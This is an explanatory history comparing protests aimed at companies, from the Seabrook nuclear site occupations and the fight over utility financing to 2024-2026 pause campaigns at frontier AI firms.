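# Protesting corporations rather than governments, from the Seabrook occupations to AI company protests

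## Why protest at a company, and how the pressure can work

Protest against a corporation is collective public action to change what a private business does, usually through boycotts, pickets, blockades or sit-ins. Two movements against technologies they considered dangerous have relied heavily on it. Between 1976 and 1989, opponents of nuclear power repeatedly tried to occupy the construction site of the Seabrook reactors in New Hampshire to stop or delay the work. The site belonged to Public Service Company of New Hampshire, an electric utility, a type of company that was then usually a regulated local monopoly. Since 2024, campaigners who fear that AI could escape human control have blocked doors, fasted and marched at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

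The Seabrook and AI movements both took their protests to company property, though a company looks like an odd target in each case. No US utility could build or run a reactor without federal permission, so a government refusal would have ended Seabrook. AI companies need no such permission, but many of the campaigners want something only governments can provide, such as a treaty.

### The reasons protesters give

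The Seabrook campaigners thought they had exhausted the ways to stop the nuclear plant through government. According to *Taking Direct Action*, a history by the Clamshell Alliance, the coalition of New England antinuclear groups that organised the first occupations, residents had testified in licensing hearings for years, and several coastal towns voted against the plant in the spring of 1976. The company and the state went ahead anyway. According to the same history, federal regulators had never refused a permit to build a nuclear plant, and on 29 June 1976 a federal licensing board approved Seabrook's. The alliance formed within three weeks, and its first 18 occupiers walked onto the site on 1 August.

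A year later the federal Environmental Protection Agency approved the plant's cooling system. Fifth Estate's *Clamshell Alliance* (1977) reports that the Clamshell spokesman Harvey Wasserman told reporters there was "no more legal recourse". That was not literally true, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed reactors, was still considering a challenge to the cooling system in the summer of 1978. The stronger complaint was that legal victories did not last. The Harvard Crimson's *STOP Seabrook Oct 6* (1979), an unsigned call to join that month's occupation, says that courts had ordered construction to halt several times and that higher courts had overruled them each time.

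AI campaigners complain more that governments are slow. In February 2026, PauseAI, a group that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. It said in its press release that the British government had promised to make AI safety a priority but had produced no legislation, "not even a consultation". PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300.

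Another reason is that the company makes the decision. Clamshell Alliance's *Founding Statement* (1976) lists ending all construction at Seabrook as its first aim, and the people building the plant worked for the utility. In San Francisco, a group called Stop the AI Race had one demand for its March 2026 rallies, according to SFist (2026). It wanted every chief executive to publicly commit to a conditional pause, which means they would stop developing more powerful models if every other major developer verifiably did the same. Part of the appeal is that a chief executive could agree to this immediately. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined a later march for the same demand, would have skipped a protest against AI in general but came because this one had an objective that someone could conceivably meet.

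People disagree about how far the decision is the company's own. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarizes the industry's position as being that no single company can risk slowing down alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a reply from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." The conditional pause is meant to get around this dispute by asking each company only for a promise that takes effect if the others join.

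Protesting at a company can also bring publicity, because a half-built reactor or a headquarters with a logo gives cameras something to film. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says that even small protests can get very good coverage because the subject is new, and lists recruitment among their main benefits. PauseAI does not expect any company or country to pause alone. It looks instead to an international treaty, or to a halt by one of the few firms on which the whole supply of AI chips depends. Its protests at AI companies are therefore mostly a way to reach people outside those companies.

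Other protesters have wanted to stop a company's work by the obstruction itself. The organisers of the October 1979 Seabrook occupation, who had broken with Clamshell's leadership over tactics, wrote in The Harvard Crimson that they would measure success by whether Seabrook closed forever, and no longer by symbolic value, media impact or arrests. They also admitted that ten years of legal challenges and three of civil disobedience had failed to stop construction. The AI movement has a similar split. Stop AI, whose members have blocked OpenAI's doors, exists because PauseAI's leaders would not let Stop AI's founders take illegal direct action, according to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

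A movement's target can also change. Clamshell had turned from the government to the company, and in September 2026 Stop the AI Race made the opposite move, announcing a march that would pass OpenAI and Anthropic and finish at San Francisco's City Hall. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, the march's organiser, Trazzi (2026), explained that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had by then called for government intervention and Washington had not answered, so the marchers would ask the mayor and Board of Supervisors to enforce a pause locally.

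### Six routes from a protest to a decision

Direct pressure consists of costs or embarrassment that protesters impose on a company themselves. It can take two forms.

- Physical delay: in March 1979 protesters tried to block the delivery of the reactor core to Seabrook, and police made 170 arrests.
- Reputation: in 2000 Greenpeace circulated a poster of Coca-Cola's cartoon polar bears on a melting ice cap, over the company's use of refrigerant gases that warm the climate, and Coca-Cola promised to drop the gases by the 2004 Olympics. The case comes from Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*.

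Indirect pressure reaches the company through someone it depends on.

- Regulators and legislators: in the summer of 1978 several hundred antinuclear protesters occupied the street outside the NRC's offices in Washington.
- Investors and lenders: in 1979 police arrested more than 1,045 people who blocked the entrance to the New York Stock Exchange on the fiftieth anniversary of the Great Crash.
- Customers: in 1995 German motorists boycotted Shell over its plan to sink an oil storage platform at sea.
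- Employees: the organisers of the September 2026 march in San Francisco asked AI company staff to walk with them.

These routes overlap. Bad publicity alone does little to a company beyond making its managers uncomfortable. It starts to cost money when customers leave, lenders ask for higher interest or engineers resign, and by then the pressure is indirect. Similarly, blocking a gate may hurt a company less through the morning of lost work than through the footage on the evening news.

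### Private politics, and why disruption might work on a firm

David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, gave the study of such conflicts its usual name, private politics. *Private Politics* (Baron 2003) defines the term as covering conflicts that the parties fight and settle without relying on the law or the government. They are "private" because neither lawmaking nor the courts impose the outcome, and "politics" because people are trying to further their interests by imposing their will on others. Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress to ban the gases in Coca-Cola's machines, but it pressured the company instead, so no legislature had to vote.

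By that definition, much protest at companies is only partly private politics. PauseAI's London marchers wanted chief executives to endorse a pause as a first step towards binding international regulation, which is public politics pursued through companies. Of the six routes, the one through regulators and legislators falls outside Baron's term, and the others fall inside it only as long as nobody turns to a court or a parliament.

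The usual history of the tactic also fits Seabrook badly. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* argues that campaigners turned to companies as new rules became rarer after the 1970s wave of US social regulation. Michael Brune, who then ran the Rainforest Action Network, thought his group could create "more democracy in the marketplace than in the government". But the Seabrook occupations began in the middle of that wave, against an industry that already had a dedicated federal regulator, and the occupiers' problem was that the regulator kept granting approvals. The AI case fits the usual history better, since the campaigns began before most of the rules were in place.

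In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, the sociologist Brayden King explains why disruption can move a company, starting with how firms make decisions. Legislatures have hearings, constituents and elections, but a corporation leaves its choices to a few senior managers and gives outsiders who own no shares very few ways to influence them, so outsiders look for ways to harm the firm if it ignores them. A firm's standing also depends on profit and shareholder value, which gives protesters something definite to threaten. King distinguishes market disruption, which interferes with a firm's ability to gain or use resources such as sales, from mediated disruption, which damages its image through third parties, chiefly the press. Each can strengthen the other, because lost sales make news and the news brings in more boycotters.

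Baron judged the evidence from share prices largely inconclusive and suspected that most boycotts fail, since people remember the ones that worked. He also pointed out that the influence of protest can be underestimated. A company may change a policy early so that no campaign ever starts, much as Congress writes bills with the president's veto in mind even though presidents veto few of them. Because this kind of influence leaves no protest to study, it is very easy to claim and very hard to check.

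### What a utility needed, and what an AI company needs

Pressure through a third party works only if the company needs that party. A US utility building a reactor in the 1970s needed approval from many people. It had to get a construction permit from the federal government before building and a separate operating licence before running the plant, and opponents could intervene in the proceedings for both. The plant's cooling system also needed federal environmental approval.

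The state controlled the money coming in. A utility commission, the state body that decides what a utility may charge, set prices so that the company could recover its costs and earn a regulated rate of return, a fixed percentage profit on its assets. In simplified form:

allowed revenue = operating costs, depreciation and taxes + (assets × allowed rate of return)

A utility with $1 billion of assets and an allowed return of 10 per cent could therefore collect $100 million a year on top of its costs. A plant ordinarily counted towards those assets only once it was running. Until then, the utility had to borrow to build it, and the interest accumulated unless the state allowed a charge for construction work in progress (CWIP), which makes customers pay a plant's financing costs before it produces electricity.

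This made the utility vulnerable to delay. Each lost year cost it a year's interest and revenue, whether the cause was protesters at the gate, a long hearing or a shortage of welders, so lenders had reason to watch for all three. Customers could hardly boycott a monopoly that supplied their electricity, but they could complain to the commission and vote for a different governor.

A frontier AI company depends on a different set of people, including investors who can supply enormous amounts of capital. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Commitments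 of that size require investors' confidence for years to come, but a company with $131 billion can withstand a bad month far more easily than a small New Hampshire utility could. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also names Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. Lawyers include even remote dangers in such lists, so this is weak evidence that embarrassment would change a decision.

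The physical inputs are scarce too. PauseAI argues for a supply-chain pause on the grounds that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML. Campaigners in other industries have targeted a firm's suppliers and distributors when the firm itself was too difficult to target or too secure to be threatened. The chips sit in data centres, which need land, electricity and usually local permission, and which may be hundreds of miles from the offices where people protest. Blocking an office door inconveniences the staff but doesn't stop a training run elsewhere, whereas anti-nuclear protesters could gather at the reactor site, which was both a symbol of the industry and the physical plant they opposed.

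Staff and customers matter more to an AI company than they did to a utility. Few people can do frontier research, and rival companies would hire them. Customers can often change suppliers, and Baron expected campaigns to be most effective where switching is easy and the public buys the product directly.

American AI companies face nothing like the reactor licence or the price hearing. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws require companies to plan and disclose, but not to get a permit before they build. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act proposed in July 2026 would require independent audits of the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).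 A Senate draft went further and would let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported that September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If that power became law, AI campaigners would have what the Seabrook campaigners had from the start, an official who could refuse permission, though that official might never do so.

### Four questions to ask of each case

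Protesters tend to claim credit for whatever happens after a protest, while companies tend to deny that the protest played any part. Four questions help to sort out these claims in cases from Seabrook to Anthropic. What did the protesters demand? What changed? Did the company make the change freely, or did a regulator, court, lender, customer or employee leave it little choice? What else could explain the change? At Seabrook, growth in New England's demand for electricity had levelled off by 1979, which weakened the case for the plant regardless of the protests.

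For the second question, a concession means only a change in what a company does or binds itself to do. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has indicated that he would support a pause in principle, which expresses sympathy but does not meet that standard. Trazzi makes the same distinction when he complains that chief executives' statements about what they expect to do are not commitments.

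The campaign over Shell's Brent Spar platform shows how pressure on a company can work. Greenpeace demanded that Shell UK not sink the platform in the North Sea, and on 30 April 1995 it put 14 activists aboard. Shell removed them after three weeks and went on towing the platform towards the dump site, so the occupation alone had not stopped the plan. Meanwhile, German television had shown the soaked activists night after night. In May the worker representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board protested, in June a boycott cut German sales by 20 to 30 per cent, and on 19 June Germany's economics minister said that his ministry would join it. Shell UK gave up the plan that month, a real concession that no new law had forced. The occupiers had given motorists a reason to boycott Shell, and the boycott is the most likely cause of the reversal, though the workers and the minister applied pressure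 in the same few weeks and nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

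## Seabrook: occupying the construction site, 1976 to 1989

### Town votes, hearings and a toppled tower

Public Service Company of New Hampshire planned two large reactors beside a salt marsh in Seabrook, a town of about 5,300 people. Seabrook voted against the plant 768 to 632 in the spring of 1976, as did other coastal towns. *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook*, Steven Wasserman's account in The Harvard Crimson, says Governor Meldrim Thomson encouraged the company to build anyway. By May 1980, Seabrook had voted twice against construction, once against moving radioactive materials through town and once against supplying the plant with water, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Antinuclear coalition set for fresh assault on Seabrook*.

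Opponents had also been fighting the plant before federal agencies since 1972. Bob Backus, a lawyer for the local Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, recalls in Clamshell Alliance's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League* that contesting a licence before the NRC was like "protesting gambling before the Las Vegas City Council". He carried on because the federal government then expected a thousand reactors by 2000. He and a fellow lawyer reasoned that the commission would have to refuse at least one to stay credible, and that Seabrook, close to a crowded beach, was the obvious candidate. Seabrook still got its construction permit in 1976. In 1975 Backus had also asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a hearing on the plant's cooling system, which would draw in billions of gallons of seawater a day and, according to the league's expert, the larvae of the local clams. That case was still open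 when the occupations began.

The Seabrook protesters' example for breaking the law came from Montague, Massachusetts, where another utility planned two reactors. On 22 February 1974 Sam Lovejoy, an organic farmer who lived on a commune there, used a crowbar to bring down 349 feet of the site's 550-foot weather-monitoring tower. He then handed himself in to the police with a written statement. According to *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey, 1986), a study based on fieldwork among the protesters, Lovejoy turned his trial into a debate about nuclear power and was acquitted on a technicality.

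The utility postponed the Montague plant indefinitely in 1976 and cancelled it in 1980. Some accounts credit Lovejoy, while Narco News gives more weight to a local campaign against the higher electricity rates that the reactors would have required. The utility might have cancelled the plant anyway, since US utilities cancelled 63 reactors between 1975 and 1980, many of them because demand for electricity was lower than forecast.

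Several of the Montague activists joined New Hampshire residents in founding the Clamshell Alliance in July 1976. They also had a model in Wyhl, West Germany, where thousands of people had occupied a reactor site the year before.

### Affinity groups, training and consensus

The alliance meant each occupation to be ten times the size of the last, growing from 20 people to 200 and then 2,000. A week before the first occupation, Guy Chichester, a carpenter and one of the founders, told a public meeting, "If they arrest 20, we'll come back with 200."

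A crowd that size could easily have rioted, so the alliance made training compulsory. Before the 1977 occupation, every recruit attended a five-to-seven-hour session, usually led by a man and a woman who had taken part in the August 1976 actions. Recruits discussed their fears and acted out confrontations with the police. The 10 to 20 people in a session then became an affinity group, which travelled, camped and made decisions together. Each group carried food, shelter and medical supplies for up to four days and had a helper off the site who could find more food or a lawyer. The guidelines for the next occupation, printed in Science for the People, barred weapons and any damage to the company's property.

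The alliance decided everything by consensus, so a proposal passed only when nobody objected. Affinity groups and local branches sent spokespeople to larger meetings, and the spokespeople carried proposals back and forth until no objections remained. A single member with a serious objection of principle could block a decision by the whole organisation. Downey explains that members put up with this because they believed industry and government were forcing nuclear power on people without their consent, and they did not want to overrule one another while fighting it.

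The method worked well among a few hundred people who had trained together, but once the alliance had 13 regions, a decision involving all of them took at least two months.

### From 18 arrests to 1,414

On 1 August 1976, 18 people walked onto the site carrying saplings to replant the marsh. They went limp when police arrested them. Three weeks later a larger group stayed on the site for 75 minutes, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Police arrested about 180 of them, though counts differ slightly.

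The alliance then spent eight months preparing. As the date approached, Thomson called the planned occupation a cover for terrorism, and the state's largest newspaper, the Manchester Union Leader, ran the headline "Leftist Groups Hope for Violence". According to the Clamshell Alliance's *Corporate and Government Surveillance of the Clamshell*, state police documents later showed that the intelligence behind these warnings came from the US Labor Party, a right-wing group led by Lyndon LaRouche. The day before the occupation, however, Thomson and the company agreed to let the protesters occupy the whole site except a newly fenced 40-acre compound that contained all the buildings.

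On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 people arrived by road, across the marsh and in lobster boats. They pitched tents on a dirt parking lot while some 300 state troopers watched from behind the fence and occasionally threw back a frisbee. The next day, according to Time's *The Siege of Seabrook*, Thomson flew in by helicopter, politely told the protesters they were trespassing and had police give them about an hour to leave. Most stayed, and police arrested 1,414 of them, or 1,415 by the alliance's count.

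Judges set bail at between $100 and $500, and most of the protesters refused to pay. They wanted the state to release everyone on personal recognizance, which requires a promise to return for trial but no deposit, so that people from other states or with earlier arrests would get the same terms as the rest. New Hampshire had to hold them in five National Guard armories. Clamshell Alliance's *The 1977 Seabrook Occupation* (2024), a memoir by one of the 276 people in the Concord armory, describes workshops on solar energy, long meetings with lawyers, and two detainees who left to buy ice cream and were arrested again when they returned.

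After almost two weeks, more than 500 people were still in custody. To keep their cases from clogging the courts, the county prosecutor agreed to release them without bail if they accepted guilty verdicts, which they could then appeal. By then the National Guard's bill had reached $290,566, the Associated Press reported in *Nuclear protesters freed on personal recognizance* (1977). State officials put the full cost at $50,000 a day, and Attorney General David Souter thought it might come to $1 million. Thomson had appealed to the nation for donations and received $4,200. On his way into court, a protester, Jack Bray, said, "We haven't stopped the Seabrook nuke," but he thought they had made their point.

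Many more people had now heard of it. Downey counts three dozen similar groups that formed around the country over the next year. Tom Wellock, a historian at the NRC, told the Boston Globe that Seabrook "nationalized consciousness about nuclear power" and that the movement's influence on policy-makers "certainly mattered" (*Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated*, 2017).

Harvey Wasserman, the Clamshell spokesman, went much further in Common Dreams (2007). He called the prisoners' release a "definitive victory over corporate power" and pointed out that no US reactor ordered since that day had been completed. That is true but proves little, because the reactors that utilities ordered from 1974 to 1976, before anyone occupied Seabrook, never went into operation either. Irwin Bupp, a lecturer at Harvard Business School, told Time in May 1977 that there was effectively already a moratorium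 on new plants. The occupation may have helped keep it in place.

### The Rath proposal and the split

The alliance wanted 18,000 occupiers for 24 June 1978, and more than 5,000 had finished training by May. That month the new attorney general, Tom Rath, offered through the press to let the alliance hold a lawful three-day rally on the site if everyone promised to leave afterwards.

Tall fences now surrounded the site, and members had been arguing for months about whether cutting them counted as violence. According to the alliance's own history, Rath knew about this quarrel and how slowly the group made decisions, and timed his offer accordingly. The Coordinating Committee, which represented the regions, first replied with conditions, including an immediate end to construction, that everyone took as a refusal.

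Local residents changed the committee's mind. Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, by a committee member from the New Hampshire coast, describes an emergency meeting at which supporters from the area, frightened by talk of a violent invasion, asked for a legal rally. All but one of the landowners who had offered camping space withdrew it, and without that land the alliance could not organise thousands of people safely. The alliance had also been founded to defend a town's right to decide its own future, so it could hardly go ahead over the town's objections. The committee accepted Rath's offer without taking the decision back to the local groups.

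Between 18,000 and 20,000 people came to the rally, including many who would never have risked arrest, and they all left on time. It was the largest Seabrook protest but among the least obstructive, because everyone had permission to be there. Thomson's rival pro-nuclear clambake drew about 1,000.

Many members were furious, some because the committee had bypassed consensus and others because the rally had done nothing to stop the plant. Downey records that critics argued civil disobedience had succeeded in 1977 only because the authorities had let the occupiers in and then set high bail. They correctly expected the state not to repeat these mistakes.

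A congress in January 1979 rejected or abandoned all 55 proposals before it. In March some 150 members spent a weekend agreeing that a 90 per cent majority could settle a deadlock. In June they still could not agree on whether to cut the fences. Those in favour formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which needed only a 75 per cent majority to make a decision.

### Cutting the fences

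Jamie Factor, a coalition member, explained the new approach to The Christian Science Monitor. Factor said people who commit civil disobedience show they feel strongly enough to go to jail. The coalition's members felt as strongly but wanted to stay out of jail, because sitting in a cell would not stop the plant.

On 6 October 1979 about 2,000 of them rushed the fence with wirecutters and bolt cutters and pulled down several sections. State troopers and National Guardsmen drove them back with tear gas, Mace, dogs, clubs and fire hoses. The Battalion (1979), a student newspaper that carried the agency story, reported only three arrests. Before the protest the new governor, Hugh Gallen, had promised to prosecute anyone who destroyed property. When reporters asked why police had let the fence-cutters go, Rath said that the authorities had to judge which remedy was most appropriate. Whether or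 not he intended it, the state avoided filling its armories with detained protesters for two weeks again by keeping people out and arresting very few.

The coalition's second attempt, in May 1980, went worse. Gallen declared a civil emergency beforehand. Some 1,500 people faced the National Guard and police from five states, and the crowd shrank each day. Police arrested about 40, mostly for trespassing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook anti-nuclear protest* puts the cost of keeping the protesters out at up to $750,000.

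Observers disagreed about who gained public sympathy. In *Seabrook Protest*, written the week after the October attempt, McKibben (1979) thought television pictures of clubs and dogs might have won back some of the sympathy the protesters had lost at the fence. Several pacifists who had opposed the action saw the evening news and carried their sleeping bags over to the protesters' camp. Arnie Alpert, who worked in the Clamshell office in 1978 and 1979, later concluded that the state had come out looking better than the demonstrators.

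The turnout supports Alpert's view more than McKibben's. More than 5,000 people had trained for an illegal occupation in 1978, but only 2,000 to 3,000 came in October 1979, and even fewer came after the pictures that were meant to win support. Many supporters of the antinuclear movement told the Monitor in 1980 that they could not condone storming the site. This evidence is rough, since none of it comes from polls.

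Mass protest then faded until the Chernobyl accident of 1986. By the summer of 1989 the first reactor was finished and had a licence for low-power tests, but a dispute over plans for evacuating the area still held up its full licence. On 4 June Clamshell members climbed over the fences on ladders and crawled under them, and the next day others blocked the gates to keep employees from getting to work. The Los Angeles Times' *Seabrook Foes Happy After 717 Arrests During Protests* reports 627 arrests on the Sunday and 90 on the Monday. Fewer than 717 people were arrested, because police arrested 75 to 100 of them twice on the Sunday alone. The plant's management called the protest an inconvenience. A failed valve in a pump, rather than the protest, delayed the first chain reaction by at least a day.

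### How much work the occupations stopped

The occupations probably stopped no more than a few days of construction in thirteen years. When 2,000 occupiers arrived in April 1977, there was hardly any work to stop, and they camped in a part of the site that the company had agreed to give up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1977), dated 6 January, records that the company's board had voted to cut activity at the site to the lowest practical level and expected to keep about 50 workers. The board did this because of Backus's case, in which the EPA's regional administrator had rejected the cooling system in November 1976.

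The timing did not help either, because all the main occupations, from August 1976 to June 1989, began on a weekend. Weekends suited volunteers with jobs, but a building site is likely to have the fewest workers then.

The longer interruptions had other causes.

| Date | Effect on construction | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| From January 1977 | Work force cut to about 50 | EPA regional office rejects the cooling system |
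| July to August 1978 | All construction halted for about three weeks | NRC suspends the permits until the EPA decides again |
| October 1979 | Probably a pause around one weekend | Attempt to occupy the site |
| March 1980 | 2,500 construction workers laid off | High interest rates |

The pause in October 1979 is an inference from McKibben's remark, a week after the attempt, that construction had "begun again".

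The NRC ordered a halt to construction on 30 June 1978, only days after the big rally. A Clamshell spokesman called the halt "the beginning of the end of nuclear power in this country", but Time's *The Endless Seabrook Saga* concluded that neither the governor nor the alliance had influenced the course of construction, and traced the order to a lawsuit. The EPA's head in Washington had overruled the regional office in 1977, and work had resumed. The New Hampshire Audubon Society and the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League then sued, and in February 1978 the court ruled that the agency had acted illegally by not letting outsiders cross-examine its experts. With the cooling system in doubt again, the NRC voted two to one to suspend work.

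The order was effective. When residents complained that they could still hear blasting, inspectors searched the site, found no sign of it and noted that the work force had fallen by 62 per cent (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1978). But the EPA approved the cooling system that August, and the builders returned immediately. Any influence the rally had on federal officials lasted only a few weeks. On the first day of renewed work, police arrested 18 Clamshell members, including six who had climbed a crane to hang a "no nukes" sign (The Harvard Crimson, *18 Arrested at Seabrook Site*).

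The company's own figures also suggest that the protesters caused little of the delay. Kirkus Reviews' *Seabrook Station* (1990), a review of Henry Bedford's history of the plant, says that the company attributed about three quarters of the delay to weather, suppliers, poor management, engineering flaws and similar problems. A company that wanted to blame others would be unlikely to exaggerate its own mismanagement. The remaining quarter includes the delays from all the hearings and lawsuits as well as the occupations.

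Direct pressure cost the company some money. It had to fence a site that had been open in August 1976, and it hired a security firm. But even if it had paid the whole $750,000 for the May 1980 weekend, that would have been about 0.024 per cent of the plant's estimated price of $3.1 billion. A company spokesman admitted that week that financing worried the company more than demonstrations did.

### The state as the protesters' opponent

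The protesters went to Public Service's land to confront the company, but they mostly dealt with the state of New Hampshire. Trespass was a crime, so police made the arrests, the National Guard provided the jails and taxpayers paid most of the bill. Governor Thomson also did much of the talking. According to Clamshell Alliance's *Mainstream Media* (2025), Public Service had little experience of controversy beyond complaints about rate increases. Thomson's warnings of terrorism turned a peaceful sit-in on a parking lot into national news.

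By refusing bail, the protesters put pressure on the state rather than the company. This cost the state hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it gave in by releasing them on the terms they had asked for. The company was not part of that bargain and conceded nothing about the plant. An Associated Press analysis at the time said the "true battle ground" was before the regulators. It quoted an unnamed lawyer, probably Backus, who thought the demonstration might be stopping the next plant without directly affecting this one.

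Public Service also worked against the alliance. Its president, William Tallman, warned that there were communists in the alliance. After the 1977 occupation, the company hired a security firm run by former federal law-enforcement officials, which had first presented its surveillance plan to the state. The alliance's history says the company tapped activists' home telephones, but the alliance's separate account of the surveillance mentions only possible wiretaps.

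The state and the company also worked so closely together that it was hard to confront one without the other. When a Clamshell group from Newburyport, Massachusetts, protested at the company's headquarters in Manchester, one of those arrested was a state police informant, who then sat in on the defendants' meetings with their lawyers. The group sued the company for violating its civil liberties, won damages and gave the money to charity. Rath later ran public and government relations for the utility that took over Public Service.

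A new governor changed less at the site than the protesters might have hoped. Gallen had beaten Thomson in November 1978 largely by opposing a CWIP charge for the unfinished reactors. He drafted a bill to ban the charge, and it passed, but he also sent the National Guard to Seabrook. State officials said they were protecting private property and not taking sides on nuclear power.

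## Seabrook: electricity rates, lenders and the utility's bankruptcy

### Who pays the interest on an unfinished plant

Public Service worried more about financing than about demonstrations because someone had to pay the interest on Seabrook's debt until the plant opened. New Hampshire did the company far more damage than the occupiers had by barring it from charging customers for that interest.

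Suppose a utility borrows $200 million at the end of each year for ten years, at 10 per cent interest, and then opens its plant.

With a CWIP charge, customers pay the interest as it falls due. They pay nothing in the first year, $20 million in the second, $40 million in the third and so on up to $180 million in the tenth, for a total of $900 million. When the plant opens, the utility owes $2 billion, the amount it spent on construction.

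Without the charge, the utility has to borrow the interest as well, and then pay interest on that. Each year its debt grows by 10 per cent and by another $200 million:

debt after ten years = $200 million × (1.10¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.10 = about $3.2 billion

| End of year | Debt if customers pay the interest | Debt if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 billion | $0.20 billion |
| 5 | $1.00 billion | $1.22 billion |
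| 8 | $1.60 billion | $2.29 billion |
| 10 | $2.00 billion | $3.19 billion |

In the last two years the utility borrows more to pay interest than to build. The debt at opening also depends heavily on the interest rate. At 15 per cent, it would be about $4.1 billion.

If the plant opens, customers pay for it with or without CWIP. Without CWIP, the utility adds the extra $1.2 billion to the assets on which it earns its regulated rate of return, so bills are lower during construction and higher afterwards. If the plant never opens, customers have paid $900 million under CWIP and received no electricity, whereas without CWIP they have paid nothing and the utility's shareholders and lenders may have to absorb the whole loss.

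That risk is one reason losing CWIP frightens lenders. The other is that a utility without CWIP has to pay interest and dividends from other earnings or new money until the plant opens, as Souter (1984) explained in *In re Public Service Company of New Hampshire*. David Souter, who as attorney general had estimated the cost of the 1977 arrests, was by then a judge on the state's Supreme Court.

Accounting rules let a utility count financing costs it expected to collect after a plant opened as current income, which could make the company look healthier than it was. *Seabrook*, a history of the project (Bupp, 1985), gives Public Service's figures for 1980. The company reported net income of $60 million, but that included $72 million it had not received and would receive only if the plant ran. Its cash income was about $5 million. It paid $48 million in dividends and spent $233 million on construction,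 raising $200 million from outside and drawing the rest from its working capital. Its lenders were relying on others to keep lending until the plant opened.

### The 1978 election and the ban

New Hampshire had traditionally not let utilities earn a return on construction work in progress (CWIP), but on 25 May 1978 its utility commission allowed Public Service to earn one on $111 million of unfinished construction. According to Bupp, rates rose by 20 per cent, half of it because of Seabrook. Bupp dates this change to May 1977, but the court records date the commission's order to May 1978, less than six months before the election for governor.

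Legislators had been introducing bills against CWIP since 1977, and Governor Thomson had vetoed one that passed. His Democratic opponent, Hugh Gallen, a Chevrolet dealer from Littleton, campaigned against the charge with bumper stickers that read "Whip CWIP — Vote Gallen", and won. Maurice Kreis, in *The Anti-CWIP Law at 40*, calls the result an upset over a three-term incumbent and attributes it to CWIP. Kreis was writing as the state's consumer advocate, whose job is to argue for lower household bills, but Bupp and local historians also describe the charge as a major issue in the campaign.

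The Clamshell Alliance's *Nukes' Achilles Heel* presents the result as a victory for a citizens' movement that included its own members. They did campaign against the rate increases, but a history of the neighbouring town of Hampton, published by the Lane Memorial Library, says the ban passed mainly because customers objected to paying for a plant that might never be finished. The protests may have helped convince people that it might not be. But a 20 per cent increase could have angered voters without the protests, and no poll shows how many of Gallen's supporters opposed nuclear power itself.

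Gallen signed the ban on 7 May 1979. The New Hampshire General Court's *Public Utility Rate Base; Exclusions* forbids a utility to charge for a construction project until it is "actually providing service to consumers". Legislators knew the ban could harm Public Service. Batchelder (1988), writing for the state's Supreme Court in *In re Public Service Co*, records that senators proposed amendments to protect the company's half share of Seabrook, but these failed. Legislators also knew that customers would eventually pay more if the plant succeeded.

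In return, the commission gave the company an emergency rate increase worth about $12 million a year in December 1979. In 1980 it also allowed a higher return on the assets already in service, to compensate investors for the extra risk. That higher return later became the state's best argument against rescuing the company.

### Selling shares in the plant

In March 1979, before the ban became law, Public Service decided to cut its ownership of Seabrook from 50 to 28 per cent by offering the difference to other utilities. Under the plan, it would stop paying construction costs for 21 months while the other owners paid its share and received a larger stake in the plant.

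That December, the company told investors in a prospectus for $30 million of bonds that it was selling part of its stake in the plant because it expected to lose CWIP. Its lawyers also sent the prospectus to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The company was also asking for higher rates, so it had a reason to stress the harm. But companies are liable for misleading bond buyers, and nobody disputed the basic point in court. In *Appeal of Legislative Utility Consumers' Council* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire accepted that without CWIP or some other revenue, the company could not support more than 28 per cent of the plant.

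The council that brought that case was a state body representing electricity customers. It had argued for the sale while fighting CWIP, but after winning that fight it went to court to block the sale. The judges called its new position untenable.

The largest buyer was to be the Massachusetts Municipal Wholesale Electric Company, a consortium of 31 small town-owned utilities. It agreed to take almost 14 per cent of Seabrook, provided its members committed to buying the power, but they committed to only about 6 per cent. According to Clamshell Alliance, many of its veterans lived in these towns and ran "don't-buy-Seabrook" campaigns through town meetings and the boards of local electricity departments, blocking more than half of the purchase.

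The company's prospectus supports the size of that claim, since a fall from 13.9 to 6 per cent is a cut of 57 per cent, but it doesn't explain why the towns said no. Bupp attributes the loss of interest to the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, which began in the same month as the offer. The two explanations are compatible, because the accident gave campaigners a frightening example to use at town meetings. The campaigners can't take credit for every refusal, though. Two Vermont utilities that had each accepted 1 per cent withdrew because the state's regulators wanted the utilities' shareholders to carry all the risk until the plant was running.

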